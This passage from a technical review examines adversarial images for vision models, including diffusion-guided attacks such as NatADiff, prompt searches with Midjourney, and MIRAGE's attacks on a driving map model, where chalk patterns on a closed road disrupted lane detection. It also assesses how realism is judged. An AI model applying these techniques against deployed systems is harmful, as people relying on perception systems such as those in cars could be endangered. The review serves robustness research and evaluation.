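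The second row provides the comparison missing from the YOLOv3 tests. Converting a photograph to noise and reconstructing it barely changed accuracy, so this process alone can't explain the drop of 4 to 8 points. It could still lower accuracy when the picture is edited, because the model then has to generate content that wasn't in the original.

Choosing the edits carefully made less difference for CLIP than for ResNet-50. Random word changes lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 for LANCE's changes, while ResNet-50 lost 1.0 point to random changes and 5.8 to LANCE's. In top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses, both classifiers did slightly worse on the random changes than on LANCE's.

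The researchers also measured how far each edit moved the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Changes of background had the largest effect, followed by changes in the type of image. This measure ignores direction, so an edit that made the object easier to recognize counts as much as one that made it harder. They then grouped similar edits to find patterns within a class. The background colour mattered most for "howler monkey", and the type of vehicle mattered most for "seat belt", although the vehicle was barely visible. Individual pictures suggest further weaknesses, such as a dog sled that ResNet-50 missed in mist and a seat belt whose buckle had changed from silver to gold, but the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about a whole class from one picture.

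Fifteen people rated a random sample of 50 edited images. They gave the images 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what the edit required, and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. In 95 percent of their judgements, they found the original label still plausible.

### How much of the drop comes from the edits?

The remaining 5 percent matters more than it seems. If an edit removes the object, the classifier is right to change its answer, but the test counts an error. The program once changed a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", and staplers have no space bar. Suppose that 5 percent of all the edited images have a wrong label and that the classifier never gives the old label for them. ResNet-50 got about 80 percent of the originals right, so these images alone would lower its accuracy by

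0.05 × 79.86 ≈ 4.0 points,

out of a total drop of 5.8. They would account for 4.3 of ViT-B's 6.4 points, all of ConvNeXt's 4.2, and 2.8 of CLIP's 8.0.

These figures are close to the worst case, since a classifier may still give the old label after the object has changed. The raters might also have rejected a few unedited ImageNet photographs, as they did in the study of edited objects, but they saw none here. But 50 images are a small sample, and the true share of wrong labels could well be 10 percent. The drop for CLIP probably remains after this correction, though the drop for ConvNeXt may not.

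A difference in the mix of classes could also distort the result. The program produced many more usable edits for some classes, such as swimming caps, than for others, such as hockey pucks, but the reported drop compares average accuracy on all originals with average accuracy on all edited images. Suppose a classifier gets 60 percent of one class and 90 percent of another right, edited or not. If the originals are split equally between the two classes, its accuracy on them is 75 percent. If 70 percent of the edited images belong to the harder class, its accuracy on those is 69 percent, and the edits appear to lower accuracy by 6 points. Comparing each edited image with its own original would avoid this problem. The reported percentages are also consistent with 576 original photographs, not all 750. With so few images, the difference has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

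Some of the edits also produce images that are not photographs. About a tenth of the edited captions changed the type of image, for example from a photo to a painting or a sketch. Changing photos to paintings lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in 14 of the 15 classes. This is a real limitation of the classifier, but it reveals little about how the classifier would do on photographs of unusual scenes.

Even a successful edit can change more than the caption mentions. When the program changed a woman into a lifeguard, the diffusion model also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. When the program changed a woman in a miniskirt into a middle-aged woman, her clothes changed too, and "miniskirt" was the correct label. The researchers found such images by hand and point out that the miniskirt edit doesn't isolate the effect of age.

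LANCE also chooses edits without using the classifier, so it measures how sensitive the classifier is to a range of plausible changes, not the worst change a determined search could find. The two results can differ greatly. ResNet-50 failed on 26 percent of edits. If failures on the same photograph were independent, 95 percent of photographs would have at least one harmful edit among ten. Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be much higher than 26 percent.

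However, searching for failures makes the labelling problem worse. If 5 percent of all edited images are mislabelled and each counts as a classifier error, they make up nearly a fifth of the 26 percent that count as errors. A search that keeps only errors would keep all the mislabelled images and discard most of the correctly labelled ones.

### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Newer editing methods use the classifier in the search again. Many attacks built on diffusion models adjust the model's internal representation of the photograph, which again leaves a great many numbers to change. In such attacks, the aim of staying close to the original conflicts with the aim of fooling the classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment (2025)* handles the two aims in separate stages, which makes the process more stable.

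*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches over written instructions instead. A vision-language model gets the photograph, its correct label, and a record of earlier attempts. It proposes one edit to the background, one to the weather, and one to the object's material or colour. The image editor FLUX.2 makes the edits, and the classifier scores the results. The program measures how close each edit came to causing an error and tells the language model which one did best, so that the next proposals can build on it. The program also combines edits, for example by adding fog to a new background, and keeps a combination only if it further lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

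The attacker needs the classifier's scores but no access to its internal workings. Within 100 attempts per photograph, the search fooled each of eight classifiers on 78 to 98 percent of 1,000 ImageNet-style images. ResNet-50 failed on 94 percent, after an average of nine attempts. Two older networks with adversarial training, meaning training on inputs chosen because a network gets them wrong, were the easiest to fool. The classifier influences the picture only through a sentence, so the search has little opportunity to insert computed noise. This is a clear advantage over mixing hundreds of thousands of internal values.

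The instructions were partly reusable. The researchers applied those that had worked against a network called Swin, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. ResNet-50 got 49 percent of the results wrong, but that figure seems to include pictures it would have missed anyway, and it gets about 24 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong. The error rate was 33 percent with instructions that the language model wrote without feedback from the classifier, so the search added about 16 points. That is still a substantial effect for a sentence written for a different photograph and a different network.

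The success rates on single photographs are harder to interpret, because the same language model that proposes the edits also checks whether the object is still there and the picture looks plausible. Suppose that in 5 percent of edits the correct label changes and the model misses it. A photograph edited nine times then has a 37 percent chance of at least one such error, and the search will probably stop there and count it as a success. Automatic image-quality scores can't detect the problem, since a sharp, attractive picture of the wrong object scores well.

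Correct answers can also count as errors because of the label list. If an instruction named another ImageNet class, Song and colleagues didn't count a prediction of that class as an error. This affected between 0.9 and 6.5 percent of instructions. But a new background can add objects that the instruction doesn't name. ImageNet's classes include "seashore", so a classifier that gives this label to a dog on a wide beach has described the picture correctly, even if the expected label was the dog's breed.

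### Keeping the rest of the picture unchanged

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to limit what the editor changes. They describe "edits leakage", in which recolouring an object also alters the details around it. They test segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel, so even a slightly shifted outline can make a correct answer look wrong. Their datasets include exact object outlines, which they use to steer the diffusion model towards the right region while it removes noise. To move or resize an object, they cut it out, place it elsewhere, and have the model fill the gap. They then discard poor images and leave out damaged regions when they score the rest.

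*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (2026)*, which tests vision-language models, checks for leakage after the edit. In one example, FLUX.2 or a similar editor turns seagulls into pigeons. A second program outlines the birds and checks that the picture has changed enough inside the outline and little outside it, allowing for a slight distortion of the whole picture. With the dog sled, this check could confirm that the edit changed only the dogs, but not that it changed only their breed. It also doesn't work for fog or a new background, where nearly every pixel is supposed to change.

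In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) edit medical images with a generator that has a built-in model of which attributes influence which others. It can show roughly how a patient's chest X-ray or mammogram would have looked if it had come from a different type of scanner (a change of camera, not of scene), or if the patient's recorded sex had been different, while mostly preserving the anatomy. The researchers judged these edits by how well they predicted a classifier's performance on real images from other sources, not by how often they caused an error. The edits predicted the direction and relative size of performance changes better than simple brightness and contrast adjustments, which can make a classifier look more reliable than it is.

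## Do errors on generated images come from the scene or from hidden pixel noise?

An attacker can generate a whole image instead of editing a photograph. This gives the search for errors more freedom, but leaves no original to compare the image with. So if a classifier gets the image wrong, the cause may be the visible scene or a faint pattern that the search added to the pixels. Only an error caused by the scene is likely to recur when someone photographs the same thing.

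### Searching a generator's inputs

The early attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator, g, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. Some GANs also take a label, so g(z, 7) is a handwritten 7 and every new z gives a different one.

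In 2018 Song and colleagues searched for values of z at which a classifier goes wrong. To make a 7 that the classifier f reads as a 1, they started from a random list z⁰ and minimized

−log f(1 | g(z, 7)) + λ₁ × average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(7 | g(z, 7)).

The first term falls as f becomes more confident that the image is a 1. The second penalizes any number in z that moves more than ε from its starting value, which keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. The third falls as c, another classifier trained along with the GAN, becomes more confident that the image is still a 7. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

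The attack caused errors in classifiers with strong protection against pixel-level perturbations. One had a proof that changing each pixel value by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 5.8 percent of digits. Song and colleagues generated thousands of digits that this classifier mislabeled, and online workers gave 88.8 percent of them the intended label. The proof still holds because it only covers images close to the digits in the dataset.

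It is less clear that the visible shape of the digits caused the errors. Song and colleagues took valid images that had fooled an adversarially trained network and tested them on a network of the same design without that training, which got 95.1 percent of them right. Perhaps the strokes were odd in a way that only the first network misread, or perhaps they contained a pattern that only worked on that network. Song and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that adds noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel value. These images fooled the undefended network more often, and it got only 78.3 percent of them right. So the fact that errors carry over to another network doesn't prove that the scene caused them.

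Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, retrained the generator itself to fool a classifier. When they trained a generator from scratch to make images that were realistic and also fooled the classifier, the changes to the generator that would improve each ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a generator that already made realistic images reduced this conflict.

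They also ran the original generator as a control. It fooled the classifier far less often, and people gave the intended label to only 66 percent of the images that counted as errors, compared with 80 percent for the retrained generator. About a third of the original generator's apparent successes were therefore badly drawn digits.

### How guidance can hide a perturbation

With a diffusion model, an attacker can influence every step of the noise removal. To get a burger that a classifier calls a banana, the attacker moves the unfinished picture in the direction

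(towards realistic pictures of burgers) + s × (towards pictures that the classifier calls a banana),

where s sets the strength of the second part. This method is adversarial classifier guidance, or plain guidance for short.

The first part allows a faint pattern, because a burger with slightly altered pixels still looks like a burger. The second part leads to the nearest picture classified as a banana, which for an ordinary classifier usually differs imperceptibly from the burger picture. An ordinary burger with a pixel-level perturbation therefore satisfies both parts, without the model drawing anything like a banana. Collins and colleagues propose this explanation and show an example in which pictures made with and without guidance are almost identical. Classifier guidance was originally designed for classifiers trained on noisy images, and that training makes them less sensitive to such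 patterns. Attackers usually target ordinary classifiers, which lack this training.

Another test by Collins and colleagues supports this explanation. They attacked ResNet-50 with guidance towards a random wrong class, and it misclassified 99.6 percent of the pictures. When they averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each picture, the error rate fell to 35.2 percent. Cropping or rotating a picture usually leaves its subject recognisable but disrupts any pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. For nearly two thirds of the pictures, the visible scene wasn't enough to cause the error. The same averaging reduced the success rate of PGD, a standard pixel-level attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, from 99.4 to 14.5 percent.

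### NatADiff

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to put features of the wrong class into the visible picture. They had noticed such features in natural errors, such as a photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks that ResNet-50 labels "snowplow". At each step, NatADiff moves the picture in the direction

−(1/β) × [ε₀ + (1 − μ)ω·v₁ + μρ·v₂] + s·g.

For the burger and the banana, the terms are:

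- ε₀ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in the unfinished picture when it has no prompt. β is the current noise level, and the minus sign means that the step removes noise.
- v₁ is the change in this estimate when the prompt is "burger". It steers the picture towards burgers.
- v₂ is the change when the prompt is "banana and burger". It steers towards pictures that combine the two classes.
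- μ divides the steering between the two prompts, and ω and ρ set their strengths. With the chosen values, μ = 0.2 and ω = ρ = 7.5, the weights are 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 for the burger and 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 for the combination.
- g is the direction in which the classifier's probability for "banana" rises fastest, scaled to length 1, and s is its strength.

An ordinary classifier can't reliably classify a half-finished, noisy picture, so the program first estimates what the finished picture x̂ will look like. It makes several transformed versions T₁(x̂), T₂(x̂) and so on, averages the classifier's scores over them, and calculates g from the average. A fine pattern that raises the banana score in one version usually has little effect in the others, so averaging weakens its influence more than that of a yellow, curved object, which raises the score in most versions.

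The program doesn't use the classifier in the earliest steps. During part of the process, it also repeatedly adds noise back and removes it, so that the diffusion model can repair damage caused by the guidance. If the finished picture doesn't fool the classifier, the program increases s and tries again, up to five times in all. One picture takes about 103 seconds.

The targeted version aims for a wrong class chosen at random. The "untargeted" version also aims for a particular class, the one whose name is closest in meaning to the correct label, as measured by CLIP. In both versions, any wrong answer counts as a success.

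Averaging over transforms raised the targeted version's average success across nine classifiers, as intended. When Collins and colleagues left it out, that average fell from 56.8 to 48.7 percent, although success against ResNet-50 rose slightly, from 96.9 to 98.7 percent. Without the combined prompt (μ = 0), the average was 52.1 percent.

### How much of NatADiff's success comes from the scene?

All the attacks in the table used ResNet-50, and Collins and colleagues then tested the images on eight other classifiers. The last two columns show how often ResNet-50 still failed after the averaging over altered copies and after DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which tends to erase fine patterns. DiffAttack edits an existing photograph with a diffusion model while keeping the result close to the original.

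| Images | ResNet-50 | Eight others, average | All nine, average | ResNet-50, altered copies | ResNet-50, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% | not given | not given |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | 17.6% | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Plain guidance, targeted | 99.6% | 31.4% | 39.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 99.9% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 65.8% | 42.4% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 73.9% | 45.9% |
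| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 51.8% | 56.8% | 85.7% | 56.3% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

NatADiff clearly transfers best. It also withstands cropping and rotation, though this is partly by design, since the attack itself averages over transformed copies.

DiffPure is a more independent test, and it suggests that NatADiff's images contain hidden patterns too. It reduced the targeted images' success rate against ResNet-50 from 96.9 to 56.3 percent, but barely changed their success rate against the other classifiers, which went from 51.8 to 51.6 percent. This is what one would expect if about 40 percent of the images had fooled ResNet-50 through a fragile pattern that only worked on that network. For the untargeted images, the gap between ResNet-50 and the other classifiers shrank from 35 to 12 points. DiffPure can also remove small visible details, so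 hidden patterns may not account for the whole difference.

We need a better baseline for the remaining errors than the 5.7 percent for clean images, because those images come from a separate collection, while NatADiff's come from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Collins and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers fail on images from this generator that weren't steered towards an error.

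Most of the errors on plainly guided pictures probably come from the generator itself. Targeted plain guidance barely changes the visible picture, and small perturbations made for ResNet-50 rarely fool other networks (PGD raised their error rate only from 5.7 to 7.3 percent), yet the other eight classifiers got 31.4 percent of these pictures wrong. The prompt was only the class name, which can be ambiguous. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. If the proper baseline is around 30 percent rather than 5.7, NatADiff raised the other classifiers' error rate by about 20 points when targeted and 33 when untargeted, instead of 46 and 59. Running the generator without guidance would measure the baseline directly.

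### Do the images resemble natural errors?

Collins and colleagues claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than images from plain guidance do. They compared the images with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of the Inception network's internal values on two sets of images, and a lower distance means the sets are more alike.

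Targeted NatADiff scored 77.3, against about 92 for plain guidance and 94.7 for the clean images. But the untargeted version, which transfers best, scored 95.9, so by this measure it is no closer to natural errors than the clean images are. DiffAttack scored 76.8 without trying to combine classes. The paper attributes this to DiffAttack starting from clean images that already have a low distance, but those images scored 94.7, which contradicts the explanation.

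The low distances may reflect the fact that the pictures confuse Inception more than the reasons they confuse it. Targeted NatADiff and DiffAttack also had much lower Inception Scores than the clean images. This score is high when the network labels each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids using either score as a main measure, partly because an attack might also fool the network that calculates them.

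A picture that combines two classes may also have no single correct label. When Collins and colleagues raised μ to 0.5, average success rose to 69.5 percent, but some pictures showed both objects and others showed only the wrong one. They chose 0.2 partly because they saw neither problem at that setting.

They then asked 22 people to judge 60 pictures each. Participants saw the correct class in 91 percent of cases, the wrong class in 7 percent, and neither in 2 percent, so wrong labels can't explain most of the classifiers' errors on these pictures. But the test covered only 148 easily recognized classes out of 1,000, and participants couldn't answer that they saw both objects. Ambiguity is probably more common among the other classes, especially in the untargeted version, which may blend two similar dog breeds so that naming the second breed isn't much of a mistake.

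### Searching over words

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched only over words to fill the blanks in a prompt. The blanks covered the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The commercial generator Midjourney then made the pictures, and the search had no access to their pixels.

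Because words can't be adjusted by small amounts, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. For each of ten animals, it started with 20 random prompts and scored each by the share of its images that ResNet-101 misclassified, plus a small bonus if CLIP still recognized the animal. Prompts with higher scores were more likely to become parents. For each word, a new prompt copied one of its two parents, and the algorithm occasionally replaced a word at random. It also removed two of the worst prompt's words from its vocabulary in each round, and stopped after eight rounds.

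ResNet-101 misclassified 4.1 percent of images generated from plain prompts, 36.5 percent with random words in the blanks, and 84.7 percent with the words found by the search. The random-word control shows that unusual scenes alone cause many errors, and the search added another 48 percentage points. Common words in the most successful prompts included "green", "stretching", "two" and "foggy". Some of these describe scenes that could easily be photographed, while others produce rare ones, such as green horses.

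The best evidence against hidden noise comes from giving the same prompts to other generators, whose new pictures would not keep any pattern from the original pixels. Prompts found with Midjourney fooled ResNet-101 on 93 percent of new Midjourney pictures, 63 percent of DALL·E 3 pictures, and 73 percent of Stable Diffusion pictures. The paper gives no results for random words with these other generators, so it is hard to say how much of the 63 or 73 percent is due to the search. One of the other generators specializes in cartoons, which a classifier trained on photographs might get wrong with almost any prompt.

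Pictures made to fool a ResNet also fooled eleven other networks 86 to 92 percent of the time, including two that the paper describes as adversarially trained. The other networks would also fail if the animal had become unrecognizable. Ten volunteers rated how much of the intended animal was present, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the CLIP reward and 3.3 without it. The higher score suggests that the animals stayed recognizable with the reward, but the volunteers didn't have to name them.

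Zhu and colleagues also searched Google for photographs that matched their harmful descriptions, such as a horse on a foggy day. ResNet-101 misclassified 42 percent of 50 such photographs, compared with 14 percent of 50 found with random words. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to explain by hidden noise, because nobody had computed the pixels of these photographs to fool the classifier.

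### Separating the possible causes

An error on a generated image can come from the scene, from a pattern made by the search, or from ordinary flaws in the generator's output. No single control deals with all three.

Regenerating an image without the edit measures the effect of the generator's own flaws. In LANCE, this control showed almost no loss of accuracy, but that result doesn't hold for every editor or model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a vision-language model judged whether a statement fitted each of 500 photographs. An image editor either removed an object or was told to change nothing. Removing an object changed 9.4 percent of the model's answers, and the control changed 3.6 percent. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the figures were 13.8 and 8.0 percent. Without the control,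 a reader might attribute every changed answer after a removal to the missing object.

Hu and colleagues build a similar control into their method, InSUR. For each attack image, the program also generates a partner from the same prompt without the attack, and limits how far the two may drift apart. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier gets the partner right:

success rate = share of pairs with a correct partner and a wrong attack image / share of pairs with a correct partner.

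The rate counts only attack images whose partners the classifier gets right. If it gets 80 of 100 partners right and fails on the attack images for 48 of those, the rate is 48/80, or 60 percent. In attacks on ResNet-50, InSUR averaged 62.0 percent over six classifiers. In a separate test, an error counted only if the answer fell outside the broader category, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark did not count. The rate in that test was 47.9 percent.

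This comparison excludes the generator's ordinary failures, but the attack image can still contain a hidden pattern that its partner lacks. Some of InSUR's changes are visible, such as fog around a castle. Cropping or slightly blurring both images could help show whether the fog causes the error. If the classifier then labels the attack image correctly while the castle is still in fog, a fine pattern probably contributed to the error. The crop or blur has to be mild enough that the classifier still labels the partner correctly, since heavy blur causes errors of its own.

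An error that transfers to other classifiers may still come from pixel noise, because an attacker can design a pixel pattern to fool several classifiers. Hu and colleagues also tested a pixel-level attack that computes its perturbation over many warped copies of the image. In the test with broader categories, its average success rate was 63.7 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for InSUR with the same warping. The perturbed images looked less natural, but their scenes were unchanged.

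Photographing a printed picture has the same limitation. If the error disappears in the new photograph, fine pixel values probably mattered, but if it remains, the cause may be either the scene or a pixel pattern that survived the process. The earlier washer experiment showed that a computed pattern can survive printing and a phone camera. Zhu and colleagues report that their images still fooled ResNet-101 after printing, but the main paper gives no success rate.

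Even building the object may not show whether an error comes from the scene or from hidden pixel noise. Hu and colleagues generated 3D objects with their attack, then rendered them again in Blender with different lighting, materials and camera settings. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 7.7 to 20.0 percent, so most of the errors remained. The attack had mainly changed the objects' fine shape and surface texture, much like the pattern that made a classifier mistake the turtle for a rifle. Such a pattern is part of the scene and would appear in a real photograph, but an ordinary object wouldn't have it unless someone added it.

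## How realistic are edited and generated images?

Even when the visible scene causes an error, the image may look fake, show something impossible, or show a scene that the classifier will never encounter in use. Researchers assess realism with human ratings, label votes, judgments from vision-language models, and the Fréchet inception distance. These measures cover different senses of realism, but none measures how often a scene occurs in use.

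### Ratings and label votes

Human ratings can show whether an image looks like a photograph if the raters also see real photographs and don't know which are which. The people who rated LANCE's edits 4.2 out of 5 for realism saw no unedited photographs, so it is unclear how they would have rated a real one. When a test includes both kinds, researchers can report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of generated images that viewers identify as generated and the share of real images that they identify as real. Guessing gives 50 percent. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in their twenties reached 88.5 percent on portraits. Most of those generated faces would therefore not pass as photographs to someone looking for signs of a fake, although a casual viewer would presumably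 miss more.

In a label vote, people say only what is in the picture, so the vote can establish that the label survives an edit even if the picture is an obvious collage. The vote is most convincing when the voters don't know the intended answer. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to show unusual things, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two annotators independently answered a multiple-choice question about each picture without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept a picture only if both annotators chose that answer and neither found a flaw such as a visible editing boundary.

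This rule also discards some good pictures. If each of the two annotators wrongly rejects 5 percent of clear cases, together they will reject almost 10 percent. That loss is acceptable because the rule helps avoid wrong labels.

### Vision-language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many recent papers use a vision-language model instead. These models do fairly well on specific questions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators that combine several reference pictures, three commercial models each matched the majority of five annotators on about 85 percent of 5,924 yes-or-no decisions. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a model mostly ranked images as people did but was too lenient on flaws such as unreadable text and glitches at boundaries. This leniency is a serious weakness when judging whether an image looks like a photograph, because such flaws often reveal that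 an image was generated.

Judges also differ in how readily they call an image fake. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 caught every generated face and had a balanced accuracy of 91.9 percent, so it must have called about 16 percent of the real faces fake. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better overall but tended to call images real. People of all ages showed little bias in either direction. An acceptance rate from a single model therefore depends on both the quality of the images and the model's bias toward calling images real or fake.

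In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) had three models judge edits that added fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear-day driving photographs. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 76 percent of the edits, GPT-4o 72 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44 percent. Gemini also accepted 99.4 percent of real photographs taken in such conditions, more than either of the others, so it wasn't simply harsher and may have detected flaws in the edits that they missed. The best editing methods ranked in the same order regardless of the judges used, and the researchers recommend using the scores only for ranking.

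On average, the judges accepted only 91.7 percent of the real snow photographs used as a baseline, while edited snow from two of the programs scored 92.5 percent. The edited snow probably scored higher because it looks more like what judges expect. Ruck and colleagues point out that real snow may be light or patchy, and that the edits may show more extreme weather. A classifier tested on the edits could therefore appear less accurate than it would be in an ordinary winter.

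### The Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images through the Inception network's internal values, or features. For each set, a program calculates the features' mean m and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. As Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, the distance is

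‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(√Σ₁ · Σ₂ · √Σ₁)),

where √ is the matrix square root and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in a set of 1,000 real photographs. A generated set with a mean of 11 and the same standard deviation is at a distance of 1 from the real set. Replacing one real photograph that has a value of 10 with a grotesque picture that has a value of 20 produces a set at a distance of only about 0.0007 from the original, so a low score for a set is very little evidence about any particular picture in it.

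Scoring a picture on its own doesn't work either. A single picture has no spread, so a picture with value x scores (x − 10)² + 4. The best possible score is 4, for a picture with exactly the average value of 10, while real photographs score 8 on average, so the formula would rank a bland generated picture above most real ones.

Two sets of images can also differ and still have a distance of zero. If half the generated pictures have a value of 8 and half a value of 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, as in the real set, even though no generated picture has a value near 10. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar example with four clusters. Wu adds that the score depends on how a program resizes and compresses the images, and that in extreme cases damaging the images improves the score.

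The number of images also affects the distance. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared the training and test pictures of CIFAR-10, which should be nearly alike, and still got a distance of about 8.1 with 10,000 images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two sets in the wrong order. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that the bias also depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for every generator doesn't solve the problem.

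At best, a low distance shows that two collections of images resemble each other, as in the comparison of NatADiff's images with natural errors. If the reference collection were a fair sample of the pictures a classifier receives in use, a low distance would be weak evidence that the generated set has a similar mix of scenes. But a test set of rare scenes should have a high distance from that collection, even if every picture looks real.

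### MIRAGE and its judges

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, use models as judges to support their claim that their images are realistic. Their method, MIRAGE, attacks map construction rather than classification. A program called MapTR uses the views from a car's six cameras to draw an overhead map of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. MIRAGE is meant to remove real boundaries from this map or add false ones.

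MIRAGE starts with camera images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and compresses each into a code z. It then repeats four steps 30 times:

1. It adds a change δ to the code, with no number in δ larger than 0.5.
2. It adds noise to the result, and a diffusion model trained on driving scenes removes it, running only the last 6 of its usual 20 steps. The model also receives the true road layout, which helps to keep the road the same.
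3. MapTR draws a map from the new images.
4. MIRAGE adjusts δ to make the map worse. A score from CLIP also steers the images towards a description such as "a wet road surface" and away from distorted cars, warped buildings and unnatural skies.

Across 100 scenes, the average number of boundaries MapTR found fell from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. When MIRAGE tried to add boundaries in another 100 scenes, the average rose from about 9 to 10.9. Two small open models judged 200 images of each kind without being given the source. The table gives the share they labeled realistic.

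| Images | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nuScenes images | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| The researchers' own footage | 100% | 100% |
| MIRAGE | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Pixel-level attack | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Visible patch by the road | 8.5% | 0% |

MIRAGE's images were rated clearly more realistic than those from the other attacks, but the comparison favored them. The pixel-level attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 steps, which is three times the common limit. The prompt also told the judges, none of whom were human, to look for noise patterns.

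The prompt also mixed two senses of realism. The judges had to answer the question "would a human driving in this environment plausibly encounter this exact scene?", and they could answer no because the picture looked fake or because the scene was unusual. Both models rejected one clean photograph because of a word painted on the road, which Gemma read as "SLOW" and InternVL3 read, apparently upside down, as "MOTS".

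The two judges also disagreed about which images were realistic. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.12 to 0.18. Kappa does tend to be low when almost every answer is yes, as Wang, Song and colleagues reply, but at MIRAGE's acceptance rates, a kappa of 0.15 means that the judges gave the same verdict on about 75 percent of images, compared with 71 percent expected by chance. Only about 70 percent of images passed both judges.

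It is unclear how much of the effect comes from shadows and wet roads. In a smaller test on three scenes, the researchers lowered the limit on δ from 0.5 to 0.08, and MIRAGE still removed 45.5 percent of the boundaries, down from 54.5 percent. At the lower limit, the image-quality score of 40.8 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 2 of the 255 steps, which leaves room for only a small or very faint shadow. DiffPure, which tends to erase fine patterns, removed 78 percent of the false boundaries but restored only a third of the missing ones. Fine patterns may therefore explain most of the false boundaries but not most of the missing ones.

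To show that the weakness is real, the researchers looked for similar failures in unmodified images. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5 percent of 6,008 nuScenes samples, but most of these errors were minor. The researchers then picked the 50 worst samples for each of three types of failure and ran a route planner on the resulting maps. The planned route left the road in 24 percent of the samples with the most missing elements and in 28 percent of those with both missing and false ones, compared with 52 percent for MIRAGE's removal attack. The researchers also found missing and false boundaries, some near strong shadows, in about 20 minutes of their own driving footage.

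So MapTR does fail on real roads, but nobody paired a generated scene with a matching real one, and we can't tell from the worst 150 of 6,008 samples how often serious failures occur. A small test on a closed road came closer to such a pairing. MIRAGE computed ground patterns for the road, and two team members copied the patterns' rough shapes in chalk and filmed the road again. MapTR stopped detecting the central divider with one drawing, and added a false crossing and part of a false boundary with the other. The paper reports no comparison with random chalk marks, which might have disrupted MapTR's output just as much.

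### Physically impossible scenes

A picture can look like a photograph and still be impossible, for example if a vase stands in front of a mirror but has no reflection. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem et al., 2026) tests whether vision-language models can find such errors. The test uses 500 groups of simple rendered scenes, each with one correct image and ten faulty versions. In the faulty versions, a shadow might point the wrong way, an object might float, a mirror might omit something, or a distant object might cover a nearer one.

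They trained three open models on 300 of the groups and tested them on other groups. The table shows macro-F1 for one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies the label wrongly, and every label counts equally.

| Test images | Is anything wrong? | Which fault is it? |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes of the same kind | 94.8 | 64.0 |
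| New shapes, materials and lighting | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| Faults produced by a different method | 77.9 | 40.8 |
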